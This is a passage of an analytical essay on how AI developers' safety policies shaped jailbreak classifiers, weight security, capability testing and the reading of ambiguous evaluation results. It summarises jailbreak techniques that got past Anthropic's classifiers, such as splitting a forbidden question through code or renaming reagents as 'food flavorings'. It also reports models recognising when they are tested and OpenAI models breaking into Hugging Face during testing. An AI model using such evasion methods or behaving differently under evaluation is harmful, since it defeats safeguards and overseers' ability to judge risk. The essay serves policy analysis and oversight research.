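The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. It increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. The version with this tolerable refusal rate was not the one that went through the long human test.

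In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". These attacks worked because one classifier checked only the question and the other checked only the answer.

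The new classifier reads the answer together with the question, which makes it harder to fool but takes 50 percent more compute than the old pair. Anthropic therefore added a first classifier that uses less compute, screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. The production version replaces this first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

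In the table below, a serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Serious breaches found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
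| The same approach with a cheap first classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Production version with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The cost has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none.

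Most of the drop in refusals seems to have come before the redesign. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop by comparing the production version's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but the old pair's rate in the 2026 comparison was already down to 0.073 percent.

None of these systems is unbreakable. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with a first classifier that uses little compute, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody has reported a universal jailbreak for the production version.

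A reader who replied to Karnofsky's essay doubted that this robustness would stop a serious attacker. He guessed that almost any model could be jailbroken with about ten hours of work, a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. The one serious breach of the production version took 30 hours to find, which is still short for such a project. Anthropic says that, besides using the classifiers, it searches past conversations for breaches, pays people to report them, and aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. An attacker who needed months of help might then have to find several jailbreaks, if Anthropic noticed each one.

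### Why many teams cooperated

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without a policy much like the one it had. He says researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he attributes much of the policy's effect to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep running costs low as the classifiers and products changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sold Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

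Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some would have prioritised the work, and the defences would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The policy gave them that goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to keep them working towards it.

In the cost model, a company could save money by preparing and testing together, but its managers might reject each request if they considered it on its own. A company-wide target addresses this problem by having managers consider the whole programme at once.

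It is less clear that the threat of a pause was what mattered. Karnofsky says most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. Anyone whose decision endangered the goal met resistance and might have to justify the decision to senior staff. He concedes that the possibility of having to stop training is a stronger incentive than embarrassment or a poor performance review, but he thinks those are strong incentives too.

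Publication also added some pressure. After Anthropic published a report on how it met the deployment standard, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that if they loosened a protection, they would have to explain why in the next update.

He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. The researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and moderate robustness across many subjects might have been better than high robustness on a few.

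### Mixed results on security

The ASL-3 security standard also led Anthropic to introduce more than 100 controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any access to the model weights. By May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, at the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

Anthropic's most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. Copying two terabytes of weights at ten megabytes a second, for instance, would take a thief more than two days, during which Anthropic might notice. The company called its first limits preliminary. It added in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that setting them had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other intrusions.

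Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he reports that employees disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by even a skilled engineer with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met this weaker requirement without the data limits. Anthropic settled the question on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, by amending a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

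Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from ordinary security. Companies need to fix many small weaknesses that aren't specific to weights, and those fixes are less impressive as a goal. Extra spending under a pause rule may therefore go to the protections the rule lists, even when others would reduce risk more.

### Why preparation for ASL-4 stalled

Anthropic had written little about ASL-4, but Karnofsky says people generally understood it to mean protecting the weights against hackers working for governments. When he wrote in February 2026, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time unless the company stopped development, possibly for years, or restricted its products severely enough to have a similar effect.

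The difficulty was foreseeable, since Christiano expected in 2023 that security against determined governments would be "extremely difficult to achieve". The reader who questioned the value of the jailbreak defences also says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the goal was unrealistic. He says they replied that the company was on track and would pause if it failed.

When Anthropic tried to plan for ASL-4, the urgency that had driven its work on ASL-3 disappeared. Karnofsky describes an unappealing choice between gambling on ambitious projects that would probably waste much effort and improving security gradually in the hope that the requirement would not arrive soon. He concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". He suggests that a runner will finish a race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

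The cost model supports this condition. With its original figures, a developer that tests thoroughly should spend $400 million on safeguards if that shortens the wait by about nine weeks or more. A developer that runs only cursory tests would need to save 40 weeks, because it is much less likely to have to pause. Thorough testing is worthwhile only if the remaining wait is less than about ten weeks, since a longer pause would cost more than a miss. If meeting the target would still take a long time after a large investment, the developer has less reason to test and therefore less reason to prepare.

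The option to abandon the rule weakens the incentive further. In the earlier example, dropping the rule and releasing the model would cost a developer $1,200 million, the same as a 12-week pause. The developer would never pause for longer than that, so spending that cut the wait from 150 weeks to 50 would save it nothing. Spending would help only if it led to a breakthrough that brought the wait below 12 weeks.

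A target can also be too easy. If Anthropic would have met the lower interpretation of its security standard anyway, it faced no wait that new spending could shorten.

However, Karnofsky's condition has a serious drawback, because a company that chooses targets it can reach is no longer asking what would make its models safe. He accepts this and says he does not think the two approaches are compatible. In a 2023 reply to Hubinger, one critic had warned that leaving the higher levels undefined gave the impression that companies would choose the strongest measures they could achieve while they kept scaling. Anthropic says it could have written an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry and set itself nonbinding public goals.

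### Safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing competitors' frameworks, and says some companies have since built classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

OpenAI's early framework gave it a clear reason to build safeguards sooner. As Karnofsky described the rules in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, so it could not sell a model with dangerous biological knowledge until it had protections that brought the risk down. By 2025 it had a two-stage filter, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with Anthropic's. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, OpenAI runs a second check that takes more computation. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

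Google DeepMind's 2024 framework created a weaker incentive to build safeguards early. It listed possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which ones a dangerous ability required. If safeguards were late, the company could halt or adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. Its staff therefore had no fixed standard to meet and could avoid a pause even when safeguards were late. Google DeepMind could still build strong safeguards, but the framework would be a smaller part of the reason.

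Smaller developers may be unable to respond to the threat of a pause. Painter recalled someone telling him that strong security could require all 30 people at a company to stop their research and work on it. Preparing for a pause would then halt the company's development almost as completely as the pause itself.

### Other explanations for the same safeguards

Developers have other reasons to build these protections, including the lawsuits and lost customers that a miss could bring and pressure from employees who fear the harm. They also have a strong commercial interest in protecting their weights from competitors.

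A good test would compare developers that had made these promises with similar ones that had not. But the leading companies adopted their frameworks at nearly the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. OpenAI may have built its biology filter because it feared a pause, but it may also have feared lawsuits or been copying Anthropic.

Comparing Anthropic's safeguards against different harms is more informative. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its strongest classifiers covered only biological weapons. A company worried mainly about lawsuits and bad publicity would have had reason to guard just as strongly against more common harms, such as fraud. The narrow focus matches the policy's threshold, but Anthropic's staff may have feared biological weapons most and written the threshold for that reason.

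The contrast between ASL-3 and ASL-4 supports the same conclusion. Urgency faded when the ASL-4 target looked out of reach, although the company faced similar staff and legal risks in both cases and conviction alone should have produced more urgency about the more dangerous models. Part of the difference may be that ASL-4 involved a harder technical problem and models that did not yet exist.

The policy may work only if employees believe in it. Karnofsky says that these policies have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously, and that a company that adopted one only to look good would probably change little. The same promise may therefore achieve less at other companies than it has at Anthropic.

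Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the idea. Christiano and Karnofsky helped develop it, Hubinger helped write Anthropic's version, and Painter's organisation advises companies on their policies. Anthropic's hiring remark and its researchers' footnote are somewhat stronger evidence because both date from before ASL-3 took effect, but they are still the company's own explanation of its conduct.

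Karnofsky's essay is the most detailed account, but he wrote it to defend a policy that kept public targets and dropped the promise to pause. His claims that embarrassment was the main pressure to build safeguards and that the ASL-4 requirements were counterproductive support that change. His doubts that the jailbreak defences were worth the effort are easier to believe because they do not help his case.

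## Whether developers test less for abilities they would rather not find

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready can still avoid a pause if it never finds the dangerous ability that would trigger one. Between 2024 and 2026, leading AI companies often gave outside testers only days to test, sometimes drew weaker performance from their own models than outsiders did, and published too little for readers to check their conclusions. They also made some tests harder and let outsiders examine unreleased models. There is little direct evidence that any company avoided a finding on purpose, partly because haste, cost and poor methods lead to the same low scores.

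Search effort is made up of several choices, and a developer can do less on any of them.

| Choice | How doing less makes a halt less likely | What a reader could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities to test | An ability that nobody tests for cannot trigger a safeguard | Abilities named in the framework but missing from the results |
| How hard the tasks are | Once every model passes the easy tests, they cannot show that a newer one is more dangerous | Scores that stop rising from one model to the next |
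| Elicitation | The model shows less of what it can do | The attempts, tools and computing allowed; higher scores from outsiders |
| Length of testing | Testers find fewer of the methods that work | The dates when testers gained and lost access |
| Which models to test | A stronger internal or updated version escapes examination | Releases that rely on an older model's results |
| Outside access | Nobody independent can correct a low score | Who tested, with what access, and who paid them |

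Company frameworks leave much about testing unspecified. Of the twelve that METR compared, seven cover elicitation and nine cover the timing or frequency of tests.

The choice of which abilities to test for matters most when a safeguard depends on one that nobody can measure well. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That account is based on monitoring by the Midas Project, a campaign group. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for long-term independent action. Its interpretation would make the safeguards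 hard to trigger until someone built a better test.

### Tests that fall behind the models

Bova and colleagues also use their detection-rate model to examine what happens when testing does not keep up with AI progress. They estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level of danger that any test detects. The tests in their model never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the estimate settles at a fixed distance below the true level, equal to one divided by the sensitivity.

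On their ten-point scale of danger, a thorough tester's estimate is about half a level too low, while a tester with a quarter of that sensitivity is about two levels too low. If danger rose by one level a year, the thorough tester would notice about six months late, on average, that models had crossed the threshold, and the weaker tester about eighteen months late, if at all.

The error grows quickly if the developer stops adding harder tests. If the tests become much less sensitive above level 6, the formula implies that even the thorough tester would, on average, place a level-10 model at about 6.4. Successive models would get similar scores while becoming much more dangerous. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, either tester has more than an 80 percent chance of failing to detect that a model has crossed it.

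Bova and colleagues also simulate a developer that spends heavily on tests at first and cuts back as competition grows. Its early tests work well because it built them to handle more capable models than it had at the time. Once its models become too capable for the tests, its estimate of the danger suddenly falls far behind the actual level. A good record with past models is therefore weak evidence that the tests will work on the next one. Starting late also costs more, because the developer has less time to build the tests and less information about how fast the danger is rising.

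The simulation assumes that competition reduces spending on tests, so it cannot show that real developers behave this way. Bova and colleagues also say that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out from published results.

Tests can fall behind for ordinary reasons, including cost. The head of the testing company EquiStamp gave an example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

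### The gap between weak and strong elicitation

Some of the clearest measurements of weak testing come from cases where somebody tested the same model again. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected these:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the test instead of Anthropic |
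| A set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Google DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |

Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it on the same RE-Bench tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores was ten times the gain from one model to the next. But Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that he picked out bad examples because public information did not allow a systematic comparison.

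Allowing repeated attempts makes a large difference to test results. A model that succeeds once in ten tries on average will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65 percent of the time. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed on that basis, but by the time of Stein-Perlman's review, both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one attempt at AI research tasks. The right measure depends on the danger. Someone writing attack software can run each version and keep the one that works, but a novice in a laboratory may be unable to tell which of ten answers is correct.

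The format of a test can also hide an improvement. OpenAI tested o3 on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. The model scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. When the test's developer, SecureBio, made both models pick every correct answer instead of one, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report. OpenAI also made another biology test harder by removing the multiple-choice answers, and explained the change clearly.

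Some of these gaps do not fit the idea that companies were avoiding bad news. Google DeepMind raised its own score. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities even with better elicitation, so Meta's weak tests did not help it avoid a halt. Its argument for safety was still wrong, because those tests could not have ruled out such abilities.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to questions about the story from Obsolete, a publication about AI, by referring the publication to the company's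 updated framework.

Published access times for outside testers are uneven. The table uses entries from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled that source from company and tester reports, and a person spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
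| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

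METR's shortest testing periods with OpenAI's models came before the *Financial Times* story, and it had more time with GPT-5 afterwards. But nearly all the periods in the table are well short of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most tests under the European Union's Code of Practice. GPT-5 came closest, since METR first received a version four weeks before release. The table is not enough to establish an industry trend, because the testers had different jobs and many companies published no times.

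A shorter testing period does not always make a test proportionally weaker, because testers can reuse their tools and many releases are smaller steps than GPT-4 was. Time matters most when a model needs a new kind of test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this, but a reader looking only for bad results would have found none from Apollo.

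By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to test a model, when they had once had weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily. Testers depend on the companies for access, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side".

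### Google's Deep Think update

A developer can also avoid an unwelcome finding by treating a stronger model as a new version of one it has already tested. Critics accused Google of this in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use much more computation on each question. Google DeepMind had promised in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) to assess risks again whenever an updated model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

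Google released an updated Deep Think on 12 February. Its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders believed was the underlying model, had scored 31.1 percent. Google published no new risk results with the update.

When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson replied that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Asked a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so if the inference is right, most of the jump came from the new model rather than the extra computing.

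Google published the missing results with that release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode. Google found that the model was below its early-warning thresholds for biological and similar weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cybersecurity, the model had passed the early-warning threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but had not reached the dangerous level. Deep Think showed no more cyber ability than the ordinary mode, even with a lot of computing power.

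Google did test the stronger mode. If it finished these tests before 12 February, as the spokesperson's second answer suggests, it was late only in publishing the results. The model card gives no testing dates, so outsiders cannot confirm this. The spokesperson's first answer is harder to defend, because if Deep Think was running on a new model, evaluations of the old model could not show that the new one was safe.

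Google's earlier conduct gives some support to both sides. It had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* for a previous version of Deep Think. According to The Decoder, tests of that version raised early warnings about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Google therefore knew that testing Deep Think separately could produce an unwelcome result, but it had published that result and added safeguards as a precaution. Google also announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think before subscribers.

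Two months later, in April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed the rule. An increase in performance now requires a full assessment only if Google also believes the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The 2025 version gave that possibility as the reason for reassessing, not as a further condition. Google may now use lighter tests to help it decide whether the condition is met. The revision does strengthen testing in one respect, by listing extra computing among the aids that testers should try to give a model.

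### What published reports let a reader check

Late reports make it hard to tell whether a model is untested or its developer has not yet published the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a tool that researches questions online, weeks after releasing the tool.

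Even published reports often omit how hard the developer looked for an ability. Stein-Perlman found that outsiders could not see most of what companies did to elicit their models' abilities. He also complained that companies published high scores and then declared an ability absent without explaining why. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or substantially beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth, but OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

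Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically. They compared each biology and chemistry test with a published list of details that outside reviewers need, and let the companies comment on the results. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation and a clear statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong. The best-documented test in Google's report at least partly met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

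These scores measure what developers reported about their testing, so a developer may have elicited a model's abilities well but left out the details. All three reports also came out before the list did. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry would probably have scored lower.

Outside testers' reports have gaps too. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the testers' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes a typical summary of a model's risks as vague about methods and based only on internal testing, with no independent access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card is similarly vague about one result. It states that the model could not give complete enough instructions for the critical stages of making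 a weapon, but it gives no score and does not explain how Google tried to elicit this ability.

### Outside access to internal models

A developer that tests a model only before release misses any harm the model does inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that public release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

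Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to unedited records of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a later progress report, METR (2026) said this access had let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It thought regular reviews of a whole company were a much more promising way to assess misalignment than tests of one model at release.

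A company determined to avoid bad news would be unlikely to volunteer for this exercise. But it was a pilot and covered misalignment, not how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

Some developers also use many outside testers for ordinary releases. One company in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used nine, including the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks.

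### A laboratory trial with novices

The most thorough test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology was a trial in the summer of 2025, described in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The organisers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

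*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the internet group (about five) completed the workflow. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate more often than it would detect one. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 other comparisons, which suggests that the models gave some help.

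The trial also showed why developers rarely run such tests before a release. Someone who ran it wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The post appeared in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results described models that had already been replaced. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had the same difficulty, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that such studies can take months to plan and run.

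A developer has an incentive to test more when cheap tests already suggest danger and it has to show that a model is safe. A harder and more realistic test may then be its best chance of avoiding a halt. By early 2025, for example, models were beating experts on written biology tests, which made it hard to argue that they were harmless. A trial in which novices still failed with a model's help could support that argument.

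### Telling avoidance from haste, cost and poor methods

These causes all lower scores in the same way, so telling them apart requires comparing a developer's tests for different abilities. A developer that is avoiding a finding will probably test least thoroughly for the abilities whose safeguards are furthest from ready, because finding one of those would delay it most. A hurried developer will probably test less thoroughly for every ability, including those whose safeguards already work.

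Testing effort should also increase once safeguards are ready if the developer had been avoiding a finding, since it could then test harder at little risk. Finishing the safeguards would make no difference if the problem was its testing methods. This comparison is less useful after precautionary activation, because the developer then has less need to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

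A company's danger tests can also be compared with the tests it runs to advertise its models. If it gives a model many attempts and ample computing in the advertising tests but only one attempt in a danger test, a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. Google had Deep Think's reasoning scores ready on the day of the update but published its risk results a week later, which suggests different priorities for publication. However, its risk tests did use the stronger mode, which is what a company trying to find danger would do.

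Cost is a plausible explanation for gaps in testing only if money would close them. A company could not blame cost if it turned down an outside tester whose costs someone else had offered to pay. Poor methods are a more plausible explanation if independent testers struggle even with plenty of time and access. Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which leaves any tester unsure how the models would behave in ordinary use.

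The most direct evidence of deliberate avoidance would be internal records showing that staff proposed a test and managers refused it because of what it might find. None of the critics discussed here has produced such records. Without them, haste is the simplest explanation for the short testing periods, and poor elicitation looks more like carelessness or a lack of resources than a deliberate choice. The Deep Think case comes closer to avoidance because Google first responded by arguing that the old evaluations were enough.

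It can also be hard to tell, inside a company, whether managers cut testing short to save time or to avoid finding something. They rarely have to forbid a test, because they can keep to the launch date when testers ask for another week. A pause rule gives them more reason to do so, since testers might use that week to find something that stops the launch. OpenAI gave testers months with GPT-4, before it had a framework that could block a release, and much less time with models released after it adopted one. Critics of pause rules would expect that change, but competition increased over the same years and could have shortened testing without any rule.

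## How developers read ambiguous test results near a threshold

Even a developer that tests thoroughly has to interpret the results. In 2025 and 2026, several AI models came close enough to a capability threshold that their developers could have argued either that the models had crossed it or that they had not. Anthropic and OpenAI treated their models as if they had crossed it when they had the matching safeguards ready. When the required response was missing or would have blocked a release, developers tended to conclude that the model had not reached the threshold or that the rule did not apply. These cases are few, and in some of them the evidence did point to less danger.

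### Where judgement comes in

Thresholds describe abilities in ordinary words rather than test scores. A model reaches OpenAI's biology threshold if it could "meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A test score can't determine how much help is meaningful, or whether a model that can do most of a junior researcher's tasks could do the whole job.

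Developers partly get around this with easier tests, which can help rule out the dangerous ability but cannot show that a model has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model passed most of the company's automated AI research tests, so those tests no longer helped rule anything out. In one set of tests, the threshold for closer scrutiny was a score above 0.6. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604.

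How a developer runs a test can also change what the result seems to show. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of AI code, the model made it 190 times faster with the company's standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold gain and about 40 hours for a 300-fold gain. The same model could therefore appear to do less than a working day of expert work with the standard tools and more than a working week with the experimental ones.

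Developers also choose the cut-offs, and can move them. In one trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures they made. It had originally treated an average below 4.5 among people using the model as an important sign of growing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered this figure to 1.8, which it thought better matched the obstacles in a real laboratory. The change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But if a future model's users averaged three, that result would raise concern only under the old cut-off.

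Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for evidence that shows neither low nor high risk. In one trial with Opus 4.6, biologists who used the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

Longer studies have not resolved the uncertainty. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was high, nine months after the model's release and despite a well-funded randomised trial. He now thinks he was wrong to imagine that models would cross a single line, early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Anthropic says its uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

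### One score, two decisions

When the evidence is ambiguous, the decision depends on who has to prove what. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, for example, a model has to plan the steps for acquiring and making a virus. A score below 0.5 rules out the level of danger that calls for ASL-3 protections, a score above 0.8 counts as evidence of it, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the influenza version.

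| Rule | Score at which safeguards apply | Decision at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unless the developer rules out danger | 0.5 or higher | Safeguards |
| Safeguards only if the developer shows danger | Above 0.8 | No safeguards |

The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on the influenza version. Under the second rule, and on this test alone, Anthropic would have had to protect Sonnet 4.5 but not the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections anyway, and it scored 0.9 on a second virus.

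A developer that must rule out danger will sometimes put safeguards on harmless models, mostly at its own expense. If it can instead wait for proof of danger, it will sometimes release dangerous models without safeguards, and the public will bear most of the harm. If the possible harm is an epidemic and the safeguards are fairly cheap, society should prefer to make developers rule out danger.

The argument is weaker when the required response is a long pause. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high. He thinks a company that paused alone during that time would look alarmist, encourage its competitors and do little to reduce the overall danger.

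A strict burden of proof also has little effect if the developer accepts weak proof. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the case was good enough.

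### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, has given the most direct testimony about how a pause rule affects the way developers judge ambiguous results. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough. He said he had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

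Karnofsky was describing Anthropic's higher thresholds, CBRN-4 and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either of them, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little public benefit.

He had reasons to present the situation this way. He had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, and evidence that the old one distorted the company's judgement helped his case. Saying that the company had still judged reasonably protected his employer and colleagues. He did not identify any particular decision that people had tried to influence, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

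His claim about pressure is still fairly credible because he was there, the admission embarrassed Anthropic, and any company facing a large loss from one answer has a reason to prefer the other. His claim that the company's calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure can sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing.

Gallagher cites the testimony as evidence that companies should not write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance. The testimony supports a narrower conclusion, because Karnofsky was describing thresholds that required safeguards Anthropic could not realistically provide in time. He does not describe the same pressure over ASL-3, which the company could meet at a reasonable cost.

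### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, without deciding whether the model had reached the biology threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as a proactive choice, which its policy allowed even when it was not sure a model needed the higher standard. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

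However, Karnofsky later explained that Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and its policy then required ASL-3. On his account, the protections were less optional than the announcement suggested, and the burden of proof worked as its designers intended, since Anthropic did not need a result showing that the risk was high before it acted.

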